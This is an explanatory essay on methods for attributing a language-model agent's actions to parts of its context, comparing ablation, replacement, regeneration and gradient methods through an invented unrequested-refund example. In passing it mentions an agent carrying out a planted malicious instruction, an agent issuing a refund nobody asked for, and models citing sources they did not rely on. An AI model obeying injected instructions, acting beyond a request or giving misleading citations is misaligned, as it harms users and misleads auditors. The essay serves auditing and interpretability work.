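# Explaining a language model's actions by changing its context, compared with integrated gradients and activation patching

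## What is being explained, and what is measured

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to continue the text. An agent is a language model connected to other programs, which use some of its text to take actions such as sending an email, cancelling a booking or paying out money. When an agent does something odd, or something ordinary that an auditor has to account for, somebody will want to know what caused it.

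The action is the output to be explained, which may be a tool call, a refusal or a final answer. The prefix is the text the model has when it produces the action: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, stored memories, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output. In one family of methods, an investigator looks for the cause in the prefix by removing or replacing a piece of it (a span) and measuring how the probability or frequency of the action changes. Two other families work inside the model. Gradient methods, of which integrated gradients is the best known, compute how sensitive the output is to each token, and activation patching swaps internal states between two runs.

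"Prefix-based counterfactual ablation" describes the first family but is not an established name. The closest phrase in the literature is "counterfactual ablation", which *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses for methods that remove segments of context and measure the change in the answer. "Context ablation" is shorter and means the same thing.

### How a prefix becomes an action

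Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the standard arithmetic for decoder-only models, the type to which Llama and Mistral belong. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions. For the position at hand the model computes a weight for each visible position $i$,

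$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is a vector for the current position, $\mathbf{k}_i$ a vector for position $i$, and $d$ their length. It then forms the weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{v}_i$ of a further set of vectors, adds this to what the position already held, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network.

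An internal state is the list of numbers at one position after one layer. A prefix of 2,000 tokens in a model of 80 layers produces 160,000 of them. The last layer's state at the last position determines a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those logits into probabilities. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and only attention moves information between positions. So a sentence near the start of the prefix can affect the next token only through internal states, and an investigator can look for its influence at either end of that path.

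An action is a stretch of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prefix $x$ and on the action's earlier tokens; Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the probability of a whole response in this way. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so most work uses the logarithm, which gives the action score:

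$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

If an action has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and the action score, which is the sum of the natural logarithms, is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. An investigator can score the same action after any version of the prefix without waiting for the model to produce it again. They append the recorded action to the new prefix, run the model once and read off the probability of each recorded token.

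The logarithm changes what counts as a big effect. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the action score, and so does a rise from 0.1 to 1. The second rise would matter much more to someone who cares about how often the agent will misbehave.

The action score also covers only one exact string. If an agent can phrase the same refund in five ways, the score for the recorded phrasing can fall because another wording became more likely, even if refunds are as common as before. Resampling addresses this by having the model generate many times from the same point and counting how often that kind of action occurs. Qian and colleagues mention other substitutes for the log-probability, such as the similarity in meaning between context and action or the output of a separately trained reward model, but leave them to future work.

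A single action usually contains several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that calls a cancellation tool with a reservation number. The choice of tool depends on the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, while the number comes from the user's request. Scoring the whole call can make both the policy and the request look crucial, though they explain different parts of it. A long identifier makes this worse, because deleting the only message that contains it will sharply lower the score of the entire call, even if the decision to cancel didn't depend on that message. One solution, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is to score only a chosen part of the output, conditional on the output before it. Liu and colleagues instead compare the recorded action with an alternative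 that lacks the commitment being audited.

Gradient methods use the derivative, or slope, of a function, which is how fast the output changes per unit of change in the input, for a very small change. A gradient is the list of slopes for all the inputs. Tokens are discrete and can't change slightly, but their embeddings consist of ordinary numbers, so software can compute the slope of the action score with respect to each number in a token's embedding. The sum of the absolute values of a token's slopes is a common form of gradient saliency. It measures sensitivity to changes too small to turn the token into another word. A slope can be close to zero at the actual input even when deleting the token would change the score a lot.

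### An invented example: the refund nobody asked for

The following case and its numbers are invented, but the events follow an illustration in Qian and colleagues' paper. A customer asks a shop's service agent where a parcel is, and the agent issues a refund the customer never requested. Nothing crashes, and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for errors would find nothing.

The prefix has four spans, in this order: the shop's policy (S1), the user's question (S2), a stored memory in which earlier refunds earned high praise (S3), and a tool result with the word "delayed" (S4). Suppose the agent can write the refund call in only one way, so that the probability of that string equals the frequency of refunds. The model gives the call the following probabilities as the prefix grows.

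| Prefix | Probability of the refund | Action score |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| S1–S2 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| S1–S3 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| S1–S4 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

Every row keeps the spans in order from the start, so no row gives the probability for a prefix that has the tool result but lacks the memory. That probability can't be calculated from the other four.

We can ask three similar questions about this refund, and they have different answers. The first is which text moved the model towards the refund (the policy, the question, the memory or the tool result), and by how much. The second is which internal states carried that influence, meaning the layers and positions at which a change would have stopped the refund. The third is what the agent would have done if the text had been different. It might have sent a tracking link, apologised, or passed the case to a human. The action score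 covers only the recorded refund, so a fall in the score doesn't show which of these the agent would have done. To find out, we have to let the model generate again from the changed text.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An investigator may establish that the memory influenced the action without knowing where in the network it had its effect. Conversely, a state in a middle layer may prove decisive but already combine the user's question with the memory, so finding it does not show which of them mattered. Liu and colleagues explicitly limit themselves to the first kind of question. Their method recovers the basis of an action in the visible history, which they distinguish from causes inside the acting model's computation. The word "internal" can mislead in this literature. Qian and colleagues use "internal factors" to mean items in the agent's record, such as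 memories and tool results, not network states.

Whichever question is at issue, the answer depends on a comparison. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method measures contributions against some reference and that none is free of assumptions. For example, the memory of praised refunds might matter a lot compared with no memory, but less compared with a memory of praised discounts. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. Most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, produce quantities relative to a chosen reference, and these count as effects of an intervention only under further assumptions that authors rarely state. Anyone who can run a language model can measure the effect of an intervention directly, by editing the prefix and observing the output.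 But this doesn't show whether the edit was a sensible stand-in for "without the memory".

### Influence on the model and support in the text

S4 shows that the parcel is late, which is a decent reason for a refund, so an auditor who reads the refund record will probably stop there. But this relation between two pieces of text would hold for any agent that issued the same refund, including one whose output did not depend on the tool result.

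*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) provides the usual terms for two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution compares the information in a source with the information in the output, and it stays valid if another model produces the same output. A contributive attribution identifies what led a particular model to its output. In that paper, the contributive sources are training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the term to context, where the contributive sources are the parts of the context that cause a statement. In their example, a model misreads a fact in an article and writes something false. Nothing in the article supports the false statement, so a corroborative search finds no source, but a contributive method should identify the sentence that the model misread.

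A citation can be correct, in that the document supports the sentence, even if the model wrote the sentence from what it learned in training and only then attached the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. It found that for up to 57% of citations, the model did not actually rely on the cited document.

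Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. They then appended four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation changed in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of cited sentences, compared with 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages.

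The results justify distrusting the citation marker. They do not identify the source of the answer, which could have been the Ledger article or the model's training. A minor objection is that the altered summary now contains a little support for the answer.

The same study shows why results from an altered prefix need to be compared with results from an unaltered one. In one variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model then cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. The high rate with the planted words therefore reflected the selection rule and was not evidence of widespread misattribution. Similarly, the refund's probability of 0.80 under the full prefix means little without a probability under another prefix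 for comparison.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Once a method has scored and ranked the four spans, the resulting explanation can be judged by whether it is plausible and whether it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. The paper's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, such as one shown to a judge who takes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

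An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

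Two of their recommendations apply directly to agents. Tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of how good an explanation looks, and they should not use human labels of the right answer, because such labels record what the model ought to have relied on. Much of the recent work still uses such labels. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark of more than 1,300 agent records in which annotators mark one component as the root cause of the behaviour. Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have driven an action and kept those on which all five agreed. A method that matches such labels agrees with careful readers. This agreement is useful, particularly when somebody planted a malicious instruction and the agent carried it out, because a reader's guess is then probably right. In the refund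 case, readers might well choose the late parcel whether or not the model relied on it.

"The process behind the output" is too vague to test. Nobody can observe it directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers fall back on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A narrower definition at least makes the proxy explicit: an explanation is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the model does under a stated intervention. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which Jacovi and Goldberg also favour. Any explanation simplifies, they argue, so a search for counterexamples will always find some, and the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. (Some authors use the word for something else altogether, namely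 how closely a model's output sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the confusion.)

The claim has to specify the intervention, because the same scores can pass under one intervention and fail under another. A common test is to delete the spans that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the action becomes less likely. Another is to keep only those spans and check whether the model still takes the action. If the memory of praised refunds appeared twice in the prefix, an explanation that named only one copy could pass the second test and fail the first.

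Huang and Chan blank out token embeddings and measure the change in output twice, first letting the attention weights readjust and then freezing them at their original values. When the weights can readjust, the measured change includes the effect of the model shifting its attention in response. When they are frozen, it mostly reflects the loss of the tokens' content. The two tests are different interventions, and neither is the correct version.

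The definition of faithfulness also allows a circular test. Leave-one-out, the form of context ablation that removes one span at a time, ranks spans by how far the action score drops. If the test deletes a method's top-ranked span and measures the drop, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it has already chosen the span with the largest drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this measurement. An empirical test of faithfulness needs an intervention other than the one that produced the scores, such as deleting several spans together or replacing a span instead of deleting it.

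## Changing the text before an action

An investigator can test whether the stored memory produced the refund by showing the model a prefix without that memory. The investigator may stop the record just before the memory, cut the memory out and close the gap, remove it along with a random selection of other spans, or replace it with a different memory. These edits give different numbers for the same span, and a paper may report any of these numbers as the span's attribution score.

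### Adding spans in order

Prefix gain follows the record in the order in which it happened. Qian and colleagues, who call it temporal gain, divide the record into components, each of which is one observation or one action by the agent. They compute the action score after the first component, then after the first two, and so on to the end. If the spans are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $\psi_i = \log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i)$ is the action score after the first $i$ of them, the prefix gain of span $i$ is

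$$g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

In the refund case, the user's question has a gain of ln(0.02/0.001) = 3.00, the memory has a gain of ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.40, and the tool result has a gain of ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29. The policy has no gain because there is no shorter prefix to compare it with. The three gains add up to about 6.7, the total rise in the action score from the policy alone to the full prefix. The gains always add up to the total rise because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once.

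The gains therefore add up to a fixed total, but how that total is divided depends on the order of the record. If the same memory appeared twice, the first copy would get nearly all the credit. If the policy required the agent to refund any parcel more than ten days late, that rule would have little effect until the tool result showed the delay. The tool result would then be credited with a gain that depended on both.

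### Removing one span from the full prefix

Leave-one-out starts from the complete prefix $x$ and takes out a single span:

$$\ell_i = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x \setminus s_i).$$

To calculate the memory's leave-one-out score, we need the probability of a refund given the policy, the question and the tool result, which the original table doesn't include. If that probability is 0.05, the score is ln(0.80/0.05) = ln 16 = 2.77, compared with a prefix gain of 3.40.

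The gap arises because the tool result is present in only one of the comparisons. Without the memory, the tool result raises the refund's probability from 0.02 to 0.05, which adds ln 2.5 = 0.92 to the action score. With the memory already there, it adds only 0.29. Each span adds less when the other is already present, but the total is the same whichever is added first (3.40 + 0.29 = 0.92 + 2.77 = 3.69). Both 3.40 and 2.77 are therefore correct. Chen and colleagues use both methods and call them complementary, because one measures the effect of introducing a component and the other measures the effect of removing it.

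For the last span the two scores always coincide. If we delete the tool result from the full prefix, we are left with exactly the prefix that ended before the tool result arrived, so both formulas subtract the same number from the same number. An auditor who runs both methods and finds that they agree on the last message has learned nothing from the agreement. (Chen and colleagues divide their leave-one-out score by the number of tokens in the action but don't do this for their incremental score, so their two values for the last component differ by that factor. The division doesn't change the ranking of spans for a given action.)

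Unlike prefix gains, leave-one-out scores don't add up to any particular total. If the memory appeared twice, deleting either copy would leave the other, so both would score close to zero. If instead the agent issues the refund only when it has both the memory and the news of the delay, deleting either one removes nearly the whole action score, and the two scores together count the same loss twice.

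### Drop and hold

Knowing that the memory mattered doesn't show which sentence in it mattered. Qian and colleagues use prefix gain to pick out the influential components, then score the sentences inside each of them in a second stage. Write $P$ for the prefix up to and including the selected component, and $s$ for one sentence of that component. The "drop" score tests whether the sentence is necessary, by removing it:

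$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid P) - \log p(a \mid P \setminus s).$$

The "hold" score tests whether the sentence is sufficient, by removing everything else:

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P).$$

The final score is the sum of the two. Drop is leave-one-out on a prefix that ends with the selected component, so in the refund case the memory's sentences are compared without the tool result in the context.

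Suppose the memory includes a sentence saying that refunds earned high praise. The refund has probability 0.60 after $P$, 0.03 after $P$ without this sentence, and 0.0006 after the sentence alone. The sentence's drop is therefore ln 20 = 3.00 and its hold is ln 0.001 = −6.91, for a sum of −3.91. Another sentence is about the customer's preferred courier. Removing it leaves the probability at 0.60, and the sentence alone gives 0.00006, so its drop is 0, its hold is −9.21 and the sum is −9.21. Hold scores will normally be negative, because a sentence without the customer or the policy gives the model little reason to act. Only the ranking matters, and the sentence about praise ranks higher.

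When we add the two formulas, the full-prefix term cancels:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P \setminus s).$$

The combined score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps when sentences repeat each other, since two sentences that both report the praise would each have a drop near zero but would still score well on hold. The drawback is that half of the score depends on how the model responds to a single sentence taken out of a record, which is about as far from its usual input as context ablation gets. Hold can also vary much more than drop, and whichever varies more decides the ranking when the two are simply added. The two sentences in the example differ by similar amounts, 2.30 on hold and 3.00 on drop, but this won't always be so.

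### Random removals and a linear model

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many spans of text at once. It takes a question, a context such as an article, and the model's response. Each span is usually one sentence of the context.

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences to keep, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest. Record the choice as a vector $v$ with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted.
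2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original response after the reduced context, and convert it to a logit, $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Repeat this $m$ times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from $v$, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

5. Use the weight $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

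The penalty, known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. ContextCite needs it to estimate 98 weights from 32 measurements in the main example, where Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica. This assumes that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose removal changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two, and found that there were often few, even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect. The measurements fell into four clusters, according to which of the two sentences the context still contained, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

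A linear model can be right only if effects are additive, and whether they are depends on the scale used to measure them. Here is the effect of the memory in the refund case on three scales, without and with the tool result.

| Scale | Effect of the memory without the tool result | Effect of the memory with the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability | 3.40 | 2.77 |
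| Logit | 4.30 | 4.33 |

The two spans seem to reinforce each other on the probability scale and to overlap on the log scale, but they are almost independent on the logit scale. The numbers are invented, and real records will rarely be this neat, but the table shows why a claim that two spans "interact" should name a scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit because probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a linear model. For a long response, whose exact wording is always improbable, the logit and the log-probability are nearly equal.

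Each random subset leaves out about half the sentences, so a ContextCite weight averages a sentence's effect over many contexts with other sentences missing, whereas a leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one sentence from the full context. Suppose a context contains two copies of a sentence, and the logit is high if at least one copy is kept and lower by $G$ if neither is. With the first copy kept, the logit is always high; with it deleted, the logit is high half the time. With enough measurements, and ignoring the penalty, each copy therefore gets a weight of $G/2$, while leave-one-out gives both zero. But two sentences that raise the logit by $G$ only when both are present also get $G/2$ each, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether either sentence would have been enough or both were necessary.

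### What deletion does to the input

All the procedures so far delete text, which may leave the model with an input that doesn't look like a real record. The measured change then mixes the effect of losing the span's content with the effect of the strange input. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, considers this problem serious enough to rule out removal for agents.

Removing text can leave the record malformed. In a dialogue, removing the agent's turn leaves two user messages in a row, and removing a tool call leaves a result with no matching call. Chen and colleagues avoid the second problem by treating a tool call and its result as one component. This keeps the record well formed, but the scores can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of its result.

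Deleting single words from a sentence often produces nonsense. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who reports "intense pain in the neck". Deleting "neck" leaves the preposition without an object, and deleting "in" leaves "neck" with nothing to attach to. The paper's program therefore parses the sentence and groups words that have to stay or go together. It can delete an adjective but not a subject. This keeps sentences grammatical, but a record made up of grammatical sentences can still make no sense as a conversation.

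Prefix gain leaves the text intact up to the cut, but some early cuts come before the model has any reason to act. The first row of the refund table gives the probability of a refund call after the policy alone, before any customer has written. Some of the question's gain of 3.00 probably reflects the arrival of a customer, which makes every customer-service action more likely. We can check this by computing the gain for another action as well. If the question raised the score of "send a tracking link" by 5, we would hardly say that it pushed the agent towards refunds. We can also start the count only after the request, but then the policy and the request get no score.

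Deleting text also shortens the prefix and moves everything after the deletion to an earlier position, and either change might affect the output on its own. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) control for this in *TPBench*, a benchmark for programs that compress dialogues. In their dialogues, a user revises an earlier choice, such as the price of a hotel, and a model has to give the current value. They deleted the turn with the revision and, separately, as a control, an irrelevant turn by the same speaker that was as close as possible in length and position. The first deletion sharply reduced the model's accuracy and the control deletion left it unchanged, so shortening alone could not explain the loss. They found a suitable control turn for all 128 dialogues from one collection and 159 of 161 from the other.

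I expect most audits of agents would benefit from such a control, and it takes little work. But it can't rule out every alternative explanation. Deleting the revision may also leave the assistant's next turn confirming a price that nobody mentioned, an inconsistency that deleting an irrelevant turn won't create.

An investigator with access to the model's internals can block attention to the span instead of changing the text, as *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) does for chunks of a model's reasoning. This keeps every token in its original position. However, later positions may already contain information from the span, so if the mask covers only the final position, the span could still affect the action indirectly.

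### Replacement instead of deletion

Replacing text instead of deleting it keeps the structure of the record. The simplest replacement is a placeholder, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention as an alternative to deletion. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) mostly replaces words or sentences of a prompt with underscores. The paper points out that, unlike removal, underscores indicate to the model that there was some input at that place. This solves the problem of the missing turn, but a row of underscores is itself unusual, and a model may respond to the text as a form with a blank or as a redacted document.

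Replacement with ordinary text is less conspicuous, but the new text has content of its own. Suppose we replace the memory of praised refunds with one about gift wrapping, and the probability of the refund falls from 0.80 to 0.06. The effect is ln(0.80/0.06) = 2.59, close to the 2.77 from deletion. If we instead write that customers complained about earlier refunds, the probability might fall to 0.004, and the effect is ln 200 = 5.30. This is nearly twice the effect of deletion, although the original memory is no more important, because it includes how much the complaints themselves lower the probability of a refund.

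The choice of replacement should therefore depend on the question. Neutral text tests whether the agent would have issued the refund if its memory had held nothing relevant. Several different neutral texts are preferable to one, since any one of them may have an effect by accident. Opposite text is better for testing whether the agent responds to the direction of the feedback or merely to the word "refund". If it responds merely to the word, a memory full of complaints about refunds could leave the probability of a refund high.

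*The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes a similar distinction for teams of agents that pass messages to one another. Deleting an agent changes what every later agent receives, so it measures the effect of the agent's presence. Measuring the effect of the particular message it sent requires substituting another message that the same agent might have sent. When the suspect text is a factual error, the correct claim is a natural replacement. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) replaces a false claim in an agent's record with a correct one and lets the agent continue. The refund memory has no such natural replacement, because it may contain no false claim to correct.

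### Scoring the recorded action or generating a new one

After any of these edits, the investigator can score the recorded action or let the model write a new one. Scoring detects very small changes in probability. If the probability of a refund falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the action score falls by 2.30, while a hundred new generations would probably contain no refund with or without the edit.

Scoring can mislead when the edit changes what the recorded words mean. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In an altered version, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The paper criticizes methods that infer, token by token, what the agent would have chosen, but the criticism applies here too. The score for "2" could stay the same even though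 the agent had gone from cautious to reckless. The same can happen in an ordinary tool call that refers to "the second item" in a list, if the edit removes the first item.

Pona and colleagues address this by describing each action by a feature that keeps its meaning, such as whether the choice is cautious, and comparing those descriptions. Goethals and colleagues do something similar for whole texts. They generate several outputs from each version of a prompt, run every output through a classifier (for toxicity or political leaning, for instance), and look for edits that change the classifications. Repetition is essential because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

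Generation also shows what the model would do instead of issuing a refund, which the action score can't. But counting refunds requires a classifier or rule to identify them, and a mistake by either one looks just like an effect of the edit.

### Keeping the later text or generating it again

Editing an early part of the record raises a further problem, because the record also contains everything the agent and its tools wrote afterwards. The airline agent that Liu and colleagues describe cancels a reservation whose number came from the user. If the agent had looked up the booking before cancelling, the number would also appear in the lookup call and its result. The agent could still read it there after we deleted it from the user's message. The cancellation's score would then hardly change, and leave-one-out would wrongly suggest that the number did not come from the user's message.

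We have measured the direct effect, which is the influence of a span when all later text stays the same. To measure the total effect, we have to delete the number and generate everything after it again. The agent then has nothing to look up, so it will probably ask the user for the number, and it won't cancel anything until it gets one. Both results are correct, because the cancellation call could take the number from the lookup, and the lookup had taken it from the user. Prefix gain would attribute the call to the user's message, since it leaves out the later text and credits the number's first appearance.

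Leave-one-out, drop and ContextCite all keep the remaining text unchanged after an edit, so none measures a total effect. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how agents should manage their context, gives two decent reasons to avoid full reruns: they are expensive, and later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. It keeps the record up to one decision and changes only what the model can see at that point.

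The weakness of the direct effect is that the later text may no longer make sense. Suppose the refund agent wrote "refunds went down well before, so I'll offer one" after reading the memory. If we delete the memory and keep this remark, the refund will remain likely, but the model will be reading a remark that it would almost never have written without the memory. Mahale measures this problem in a small artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Two of the steps affect nothing. A retrieval step takes either value with equal chance, and an executing step copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the execution. In a typical run the two match, so flipping the retrieval and keeping the recorded execution creates a mismatch that the chain itself would produce only one time in ten. Mahale advises reporting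 how plausible the edited sequence is next to every direct effect.

Regenerating a step can make it appear to matter when it did nothing. Shah (2026) found this problem while building a tool for tracing agents' failures, described in *Causal Agent Replay*. The tool's basic edit redraws one of the agent's steps from the same model, so that the replacement is always something the agent might have written, and then runs the agent forward many times. The tool can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the context or swap the model. Each run redraws every step after the edit, so the outcome can change just because a later, decisive step turned out differently.

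Mahale's chain shows how severe this problem can be. In a run where the retrieval and the execution are both 1, the outcome is 1. Redrawing the first idle step and everything after it lowers the average outcome to 0.5, and so does redrawing the retrieval and everything after it. The idle step therefore has the same measured effect as the decisive one, and Mahale proves that this is true in every run of this chain.

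Shah blames the latest step whose redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, reasoning that the outcome was settled after that. Mahale instead reuses the original run's random numbers for all later steps. In the run above, the idle steps then score exactly zero and the retrieval scores −0.50, of which −0.25 is direct and −0.25 passes through the execution. Over 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule picked the execution every time, while the retrieval had the largest effect by Mahale's measure in 52. Mahale doesn't count this against Shah, because Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's finds the step whose own choice made the difference.

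Reusing random numbers is straightforward in a four-step chain but much harder with a language model, whose later contexts soon stop matching the original ones. It can also give a false zero. In the one run in ten where the execution reverses the retrieval, the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, so the decisive step appears to have no effect. Redrawing also fails when the agent would make the same choice every time, because the replacement is identical to the original and the effect is zero however important the step was. Mahale rightly describes this as "the absence of a measurement". Neither a user's message nor a tool result can be redrawn from the agent.

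For edits to the text, a control group removes much of the difficulty. We can rerun the agent from the same point with the span unchanged, and compare the edited reruns with these rather than with the single recorded run. In Mahale's chain, an edit to the first idle step would give an average outcome of 0.5 in both sets, so its effect would be zero. The average is 0.95 with the retrieval held at 1 and 0.5 with it redrawn, so the decisive step still stands out.

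Even with a control group, a rerun needs new tool results once the agent departs from the logged run, because the logged results no longer match its calls. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. A rerun of the refund case would also need a simulated shop, and a simulated customer if the agent asks a question. The total effect would then depend partly on how the simulations behave.

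## Integrated gradients and activation patching

Context ablation requires only the model's probability for the action. Gradient methods and activation patching also require access to the model's embeddings, internal states or gradients. With this access, a gradient method can score every token of the prefix at once, and patching can locate the influence of a piece of text at each layer.

### Gradient saliency

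Let $F$ be the action score as a function of the prefix's embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$, with the recorded action held fixed. Once the model has run, a single backward pass, which works back from the output layer by layer, gives the slopes for all the tokens at once. The gradient saliency of token $t$ is the size of its slopes:

$$G_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert.$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Euclidean length $G_t$ (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of the sum of absolute values. It shows that moving a token's embedding a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction with the most effect changes the output by about $\varepsilon G_t$. In one example, a small Llama model completes a description of a person's politics. The word "liberal" is most sensitive to the token "Columbia", and "conservative" to "the South".

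For the refund, gradient saliency gives each token of the policy, question, memory and tool result a positive number, which doesn't show whether the token made the refund more or less likely. A common variant, gradient times input, gives signed numbers. It multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the token's embedding and adds up the products, which estimates how much the action score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is exact if the slopes stay constant as the embedding shrinks, but in a deep network they rarely do.

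### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses slopes from many points between the real input and a baseline. Write $E$ for all the real embeddings together and $E'$ for the baseline embeddings. The score of token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(E' + \alpha(E - E')\big)}{\partial e_t}\, d\alpha.$$

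At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the real prefix, and in between every token is a blend of the two. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Choose a baseline embedding for every token.
2. For $k = 1, \dots, m$, build the input that lies $k/m$ of the way from the baseline to the real prefix, and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the $m$ gradients.
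4. Multiply each token's average gradient by the difference between its real and baseline embeddings, number by number, and add up the products.

The scores of all the tokens add up to $F(E) - F(E')$, a property called completeness. If the computed scores miss this total, $m$ is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Passing this check only shows that the sum is close to the integral. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 on a small sentiment classifier. The average discrepancy fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the explanations did hardly any better in tests that masked the highest-scoring words.

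Each token would get a signed refund score, and by completeness these scores would sum to the action score after the real prefix minus the action score after the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. This works when the output is a probability, but a log-probability of zero means that the refund is certain. Scores based on log-probabilities therefore always divide up a difference, and an auditor needs to know the action score at the baseline to interpret them.

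The model computes each token of the recorded refund call from the prefix and the call's earlier tokens. If the baseline blanks those earlier tokens along with the prefix, they receive part of the attribution. To explain the call by the prefix alone, we keep the call's own tokens at their real values along the whole path.

### What stands for an absent token

A black image is a natural baseline for image models because it is a valid input that shows nothing. Text has no such input, so Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding, which they concede corresponds to no valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

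Enguehard objects that the zero vector could be close to the embedding of a meaningful word. So could the embedding of the padding token, which software uses to bring texts to equal length, because the model never learns an embedding for it. He prefers the mask token, which replaces hidden words in the training of models such as BERT. In his experiments on three small models of that type, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token than with the padding token. Most agents, however, run on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) can use a mask because its model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. It notes that ordinary autoregressive models have no trained equivalent and never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information.

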